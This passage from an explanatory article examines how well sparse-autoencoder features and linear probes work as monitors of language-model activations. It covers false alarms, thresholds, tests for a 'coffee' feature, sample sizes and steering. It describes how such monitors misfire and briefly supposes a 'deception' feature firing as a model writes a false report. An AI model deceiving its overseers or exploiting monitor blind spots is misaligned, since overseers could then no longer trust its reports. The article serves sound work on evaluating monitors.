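These rates can't be used to rank the detectors, because each row uses different text. Mathematics problems rarely contain alarming words, so even a detector that relied only on words could do well on them. Prompts that merely sound harmful are a much better test for errors like the coffin one, and the linear probes did badly on them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* also found that these probes clearly beat a word-based method on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but lost much of this advantage on an independent set.

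A small number of harmless prompts that sound harmful can cause most of a detector's false alarms. Suppose one in 100 harmless prompts sounds harmful, and the detector flags 35% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is about 0.45%, and the prompts that sound harmful cause 78% of the false alarms. If the harm is rare, even this overall rate would make most alarms false.

Thresholds also need checking on new text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't carry over to another. In three of the six models tested with Chen and colleagues' detector, once the test included unfamiliar harmless text, the detector usually scored a random harmless text as more suspicious than a random unsafe one. Adjusting the scores within each group, using 1% of the unsafe texts and 1% of the unfamiliar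 harmless ones, reduced the false-positive rate to at most 4.1%. But the adjustment used some of the unfamiliar text, so the result doesn't show how the detector would handle another new subject.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests another use for probes: screening all traffic with little compute and passing suspicious cases to a separate classifier. That classifier may not repeat the probe's mistakes, because a probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did.

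### Do SAEs trained for meaning fire less on unrelated text?

Another approach is to improve the features themselves. Bhalla and colleagues trained temporal SAEs with an objective that rewards some features for staying similar on neighbouring tokens. Classifiers that used a few temporal SAE features identified the subject of an exam question more accurately than classifiers that used ordinary SAE features, and they were almost as accurate at identifying parts of speech.

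Bhalla and colleagues also measured how sharply features change from one token to the next, relative to the change in the model's vector. In Gemma 2 2B, the value was 0.10 for the features rewarded for stability and 0.15 for the corresponding features of a Matryoshka SAE. But the labels were no more accurate, with an average score of 0.83 for the temporal SAE and for both kinds of ordinary SAE. The label score is the closest the study comes to measuring distant activation, though such scores can miss rare false firings.

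Stability can also keep a feature firing for longer. Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. The temporal SAE's most active features mostly changed where one part ended and the next began, and their labels matched the subject. But some features kept firing in later, unrelated parts. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model itself retains earlier context. The continued firing wouldn't matter for a monitor that flags whole documents, because the concept did occur earlier, but it would mislead someone looking for the relevant passage.

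Temporal SAEs also helped expose a shortcut in data that Anthropic had collected to train models to be harmless. People had marked the response they preferred in each pair. Features for crime and violence were more active on the rejected responses, as expected, but so were features for formal language and quotations. Bhalla and colleagues found that this was because the rejected responses tended to be longer. A Matryoshka SAE instead highlighted features such as "specific bicycle components", which did not help explain the difference. A classifier trained on the temporal features could still learn to treat long responses as harmful unless someone corrected the data.

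In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) build the relation between general and specific concepts into the SAE. Each general feature, such as marriage, has its own set of specific features, such as divorce and engagement, which can fire only when the general feature does. This reduced absorption in Gemma 2 2B, which should help with missed cases more than with false firings.

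They also translated English sentences and compared the eight most active features on the last token of each version. English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 of these features in the hierarchical SAE and 3.1 in an ordinary one. This is a modest gain, and more than half of the top features still differed between the two languages.

Features based on sound and spelling also remained. Muchane and colleagues show how both SAEs represent a token in a text about Peyo, the creator of the Smurfs. The ordinary SAE used features for words ending in "ey" and words with "Pe", and none of its 32 active features was about comics. The hierarchical SAE used a feature for words that sound like "pay", with a more specific feature for "Pey", but it also used one for comic books.

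The model's vector contains information about the word's form, and the SAE has to reconstruct that vector, so the spelling features aren't necessarily a defect. Someone who wants to detect text about comics is better off with the hierarchical SAE here, provided they choose the comics feature and not the one for "Pey".

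## How can a feature be tested before anyone relies on it?

Before testing a feature, a user has to write down what it should detect. For a feature labelled "references to coffee", the user might want it to fire on texts that mention the drink, its beans or its preparation, and count only activations above 5 as firing. This criterion and the test items below are invented.

### Six tests for "references to coffee"

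1. **Read examples from every activation range.** Sort the texts that activate the feature by strength, divide them into ten equal groups and read several from each, as EleutherAI does when scoring labels. Texts about coffins count against the label if they activate the feature above the threshold. If coffins appear only below it, the label is incomplete but the monitor may still work.

2. **List the tokens that carry most of the activation.** "Coffee", "espresso" and "latte" fit the label, while "coff" and other word fragments count against it unless they occur only in coffee words. Ma and colleagues rank tokens by average activation, which brings up rare tokens that hardly affect the total, so it is worth ranking them by total activation too.

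3. **Try look-alike words and other senses.** Examples are "The coffin was made of oak", "The city's coffers are empty" and "She wrote the program in Java". Coffee must not come up anywhere else in these texts, because attention could carry it to the test word. Firing on "coffin" and "coffers" suggests that the feature follows spelling. Firing on "Java" suggests that it follows a word regardless of its meaning.

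4. **Put the trigger word into unrelated text.** Take a paragraph about tax law and make three copies, adding "coffee" to one, "coff" to another and a random word to the last. The feature should fire on the copy with "coffee", which now mentions coffee. A similar response to "coff" or the random word counts against the label. Many supposed reasoning features failed a test of this kind, though without the random word as a control.

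5. **Express the concept without its usual words.** Start with "He ordered a double espresso", then try "She ground the dark beans, poured hot water over them and drank the result black". If the feature stays silent on both, it misses much of what its label covers. Silence on "He needs his morning brew" is weaker evidence, since the brew could be tea.

6. **Repeat the tests in another language.** In German, coffee is "Kaffee", a coffin is "Sarg" and a suitcase is "Koffer". Firing on "Koffer" would point to spelling. Firing on "Sarg" would mean that the feature really does respond to coffins, since the word looks nothing like "coffee". Silence on "Kaffee" counts against the claim that the feature represents the concept, but it doesn't matter to someone who monitors only English text.

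The layer-29 coffee feature does badly on look-alikes and apparently on coverage too. Ronge and colleagues do not report a translation test for it.

It is easier to score such tests when every text comes from a template with known properties. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". They knew both names and their order in every sentence, so they could calculate how well a feature matched an interpretation such as "the recipient is Mary". They scored the match by F1:

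$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

A coffee feature with a precision of 64% and a sensitivity of 80% would have an F1 score of 0.71. Makelov and colleagues also edited features based on their interpretations to check whether the model's answer changed as expected. They acknowledge that identifying the relevant properties can take a lot of work for each new task. Texts made from a template are also much more uniform than those a monitor would receive.

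### How many texts without the concept are needed?

Texts written to fool a feature can reveal what kinds of mistakes it makes, but not how often it makes them in normal use. Measuring that takes a random sample of texts like those the monitor will screen. If the false-positive rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no false alarm in $n$ independent texts without the concept is $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

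$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is about 2.996. To claim a false-positive rate below 1 in 10,000, a user needs about 30,000 texts with no false alarms. The table shows how many more they need if one or two false alarms occur.

| Claimed false-positive rate | No false alarms | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
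| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

A computer can run all the texts through the model, so a person has to read only those that trigger an alarm.

Tests of labels usually involve far fewer texts. The relevance test in the coffee study used four irrelevant sentences, so even if the feature had not fired on any of them, its false-positive rate could have been as high as 53%. A label that wrongly matches none of EleutherAI's 20 random texts could still match up to 14% of such texts.

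The rule holds only if the texts are independent. If someone generates 30,000 texts from 300 templates, and the feature treats all texts from one template alike, the sample counts as only 300 texts and supports a claim of 1 in 100. The texts also have to resemble the monitor's real input in subject and length. For example, a test in which the feature never misfires on messages to a café doesn't support any claim about messages to an undertaker.

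Testing many features on the same sample can also make one look more reliable than it is. Suppose 20 candidate features each have a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them produces no false alarms in 30,000 texts is 64%. A user who keeps that feature and reports a rate below 1 in 10,000 would be wrong. Choosing the feature on one set of texts and measuring its rate on another avoids this bias.

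The same formula applies to missed cases. To claim that a feature catches at least 95% of coffee texts, the user needs to test it on about 60 texts that mention coffee and find no misses. They must find these texts without using the feature, since otherwise the sample would leave out the texts that the feature misses. Sixty coffee texts are easy to find, but there may not be that many real examples of a rare harm.

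### The case for judging features by their effects on output

Ronge and colleagues think researchers should pay less attention to what activates a feature and more to how the feature affects the output. They would ask how manipulating a feature changes the model's behaviour and how reliably we can predict those changes, because a label based on input texts can be a poor guide to both. They cite London's 2019 argument about medicine that when we don't fully understand causes, careful testing of accuracy and reliability should come before demands for explanation.

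In Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues measured a feature's influence by ablation, which means setting the feature to zero and recording how the model's prediction changes. They also used attribution, which estimates the same effect with less compute. Attribution agreed with ablation much better than activation strength did, so a feature that fires strongly doesn't necessarily have much influence on the output.

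Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show why activations alone can't, in general, establish whether a feature affects a model's output. In one of their examples, two quantities inside a model always have the same value on ordinary text, but the output depends only on the second. The first quantity therefore predicts the output perfectly, even though changing it alone has no effect.

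They compared two ways of predicting what happens when a single feature is set to zero, using SAEs for four models, including Llama 3.1 8B. One fits a line to how the feature's direction and the output vary together on ordinary text. The other uses the model's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change. The gradient correctly predicted whether the output would go up or down in 91–97% of cases, and the fitted line in only 17–35%. The line did worse than guessing partly because it used only the last token. It predicted no change for features that never fired on that token, and predictions of no change counted as wrong.

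The gradient is reliable only for moderate changes. When Guo and colleagues steered features at five times their highest observed activation, the measured effect usually differed from the gradient's estimate by more than half that estimate. They still recommend activation scores for finding candidate features, whose effects can then be tested.

### How erratic is steering?

Ronge and colleagues found that steering itself can have unexpected results. The table shows three cases, with the steering coefficient in brackets.

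| Feature's label | Prompt | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of tennis and related terms | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | Soccer (1); tennis, then other sports (2) |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | Margarita | Coffee (5); hot tea, then coffee (6 and 8) |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird | American robin (2, 5 and 10) |

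In the tennis result, a coefficient of 1 could have made "tennis" much more likely without Llama producing the word, because Llama sampled its words partly at random. Measuring the probability of "tennis" at each coefficient would show whether it rises steadily. The tea result may be an early sign of damage to the model, since its grammar starts to fail at a coefficient of 8.

The pigeon feature's result is harder to explain as chance, because the answer was the same at all three strengths even though the feature fires on "Racing Pigeon". But the feature's label also mentions "airborne topics", which arguably include robins.

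These cases support Ronge and colleagues' doubts about using features to control a model. They also make steering a less reliable way to check a label, since a surprising output may be due to a wrong label, a badly chosen coefficient or chance. Anyone who checks a label this way should try several strengths and prompts, generate many continuations for each, and compare the results with those from steering along random directions.

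How easily features steer also varies with depth. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested features at a range of strengths in a model with 9 billion parameters. Among the features left after the study discarded those with very little effect on the output, 2.7% in layer 20 did not respond at any strength, compared with 46% in layer 36. A feature late in a model may therefore fail to steer for reasons unrelated to its label.

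### Do interpretable features also steer well?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared how interpretable the SAEs were with how well they steered the models. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could use a feature's label to predict where the feature fires. For steering, a language model judged whether the output contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

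Kendall's $\tau$ between the rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance was 0.298, on a scale from −1 (the rankings disagree on every pair) to 1 (they agree on every pair). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Wang and colleagues then kept only features that, when amplified, greatly changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering in all three models. In Gemma 2 2B, the average score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on a scale from 0 to 2. But $\tau$ fell to 0.08, not statistically different from zero. They conclude that once the best features have been selected, interpretability can't predict which SAEs will steer well.

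The fall in $\tau$ is less certain than this suggests, because the 95% intervals overlap (0.16 to 0.42 before selection and −0.06 to 0.22 after it). The study compares averages for whole SAEs, so it can't show whether a coffee feature with an accurate label steers better than one with a misleading label in the same SAE.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, looked at single features, taking 100 at random from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most:

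- **Input score:** the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also among those 20.
- **Output score:** how much amplifying the feature raises the most favoured of those 20 tokens after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were highest in the early layers and output scores in the late ones, while features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. The input score is a poor measure of how well a feature detects a concept because it is higher for features that promote the same words they fire on. The well-behaved coffee feature in Llama is in a middle layer and fires on Japanese words for coffee.

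Arad and colleagues report that choosing features by output score made steering two to three times as effective as Wu and colleagues had found in *AxBench*. Part of that gain comes from a difference in setup, since their scores were higher than those in *AxBench* even without choosing features. In their own tests, choosing features raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31.

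### Can steering validate a feature meant only for detection?

Steering mostly can't show whether a feature fires on unrelated text, because steering and firing depend on different parts of the SAE. The encoder's weights and offset determine when a feature fires, but they play no part in steering that adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream. Two features could have the same direction but different encoder weights, so that one fires only on coffee and the other fires on both coffee and coffins. Every steering test would give the same result for both, even though the second would mistake text about coffins for text about coffee. In a trained SAE, the encoder weights and the direction are usually somewhat similar, so steering can still hint at what the feature detects.

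A good detector can also fail a steering test. Arad and colleagues describe a feature that fires strongly on the word "primary". Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Someone could still use this feature to detect the word, just as a linear probe can be an excellent monitor even if nobody has steered with it.

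Steering can still help users decide what to test next. If turning down a coffee feature makes a model write "casket" instead of "coffin", the next step is to measure how strongly the feature fires on "coffin", "coffers" and similar words. Users also need evidence about outputs if they want an alarm to show what the model is doing, not just what the text contains. If a "deception" feature fires while a model writes a false report, for example, they need to know whether removing the feature changes the report. The feature's error rates are enough for a monitor that only has to find texts about coffee.

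### What to do with a feature that fails

If a feature fails because it responds consistently to something other than its label, it needs a new label. "Words containing 'coff'" may describe the layer-29 feature well, and a researcher studying spelling could then use it. A feature in layer 1 already has the label "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins", which at least lets users see the overlap. A new label needs testing on new texts, because whoever wrote it had already seen the old ones.

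Narrowing a feature's use makes sense when its errors are limited to certain cases. If the false firings are weak, a higher threshold may remove them. If they are strong but come from a subject that rarely appears in the monitor's input, the feature may still be precise enough for that input. For example, a café could sort its reviews with a coffee feature that also fires on coffins, since the reviews would rarely mention coffins. A feature that works only in English can still screen English text.

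Combining features helps when one covers what another misses, or when one can cancel another's false firings. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) suggests that adding closely related features can improve steering, because selecting only the features with the highest statistical scores left out others that worked about as well. That result is about steering, so it doesn't show that adding features would improve a detector. A combination of features is a new detector, so its error rates must be measured on fresh texts.

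A feature isn't worth keeping as a monitor if it fires on almost everything at every useful threshold, or if its errors have no common cause. It also isn't worth keeping if a linear probe catches more cases at the same false-positive rate. Users can train the probe on the labelled texts they collected to test the feature, as long as they set some aside to measure the probe's errors.
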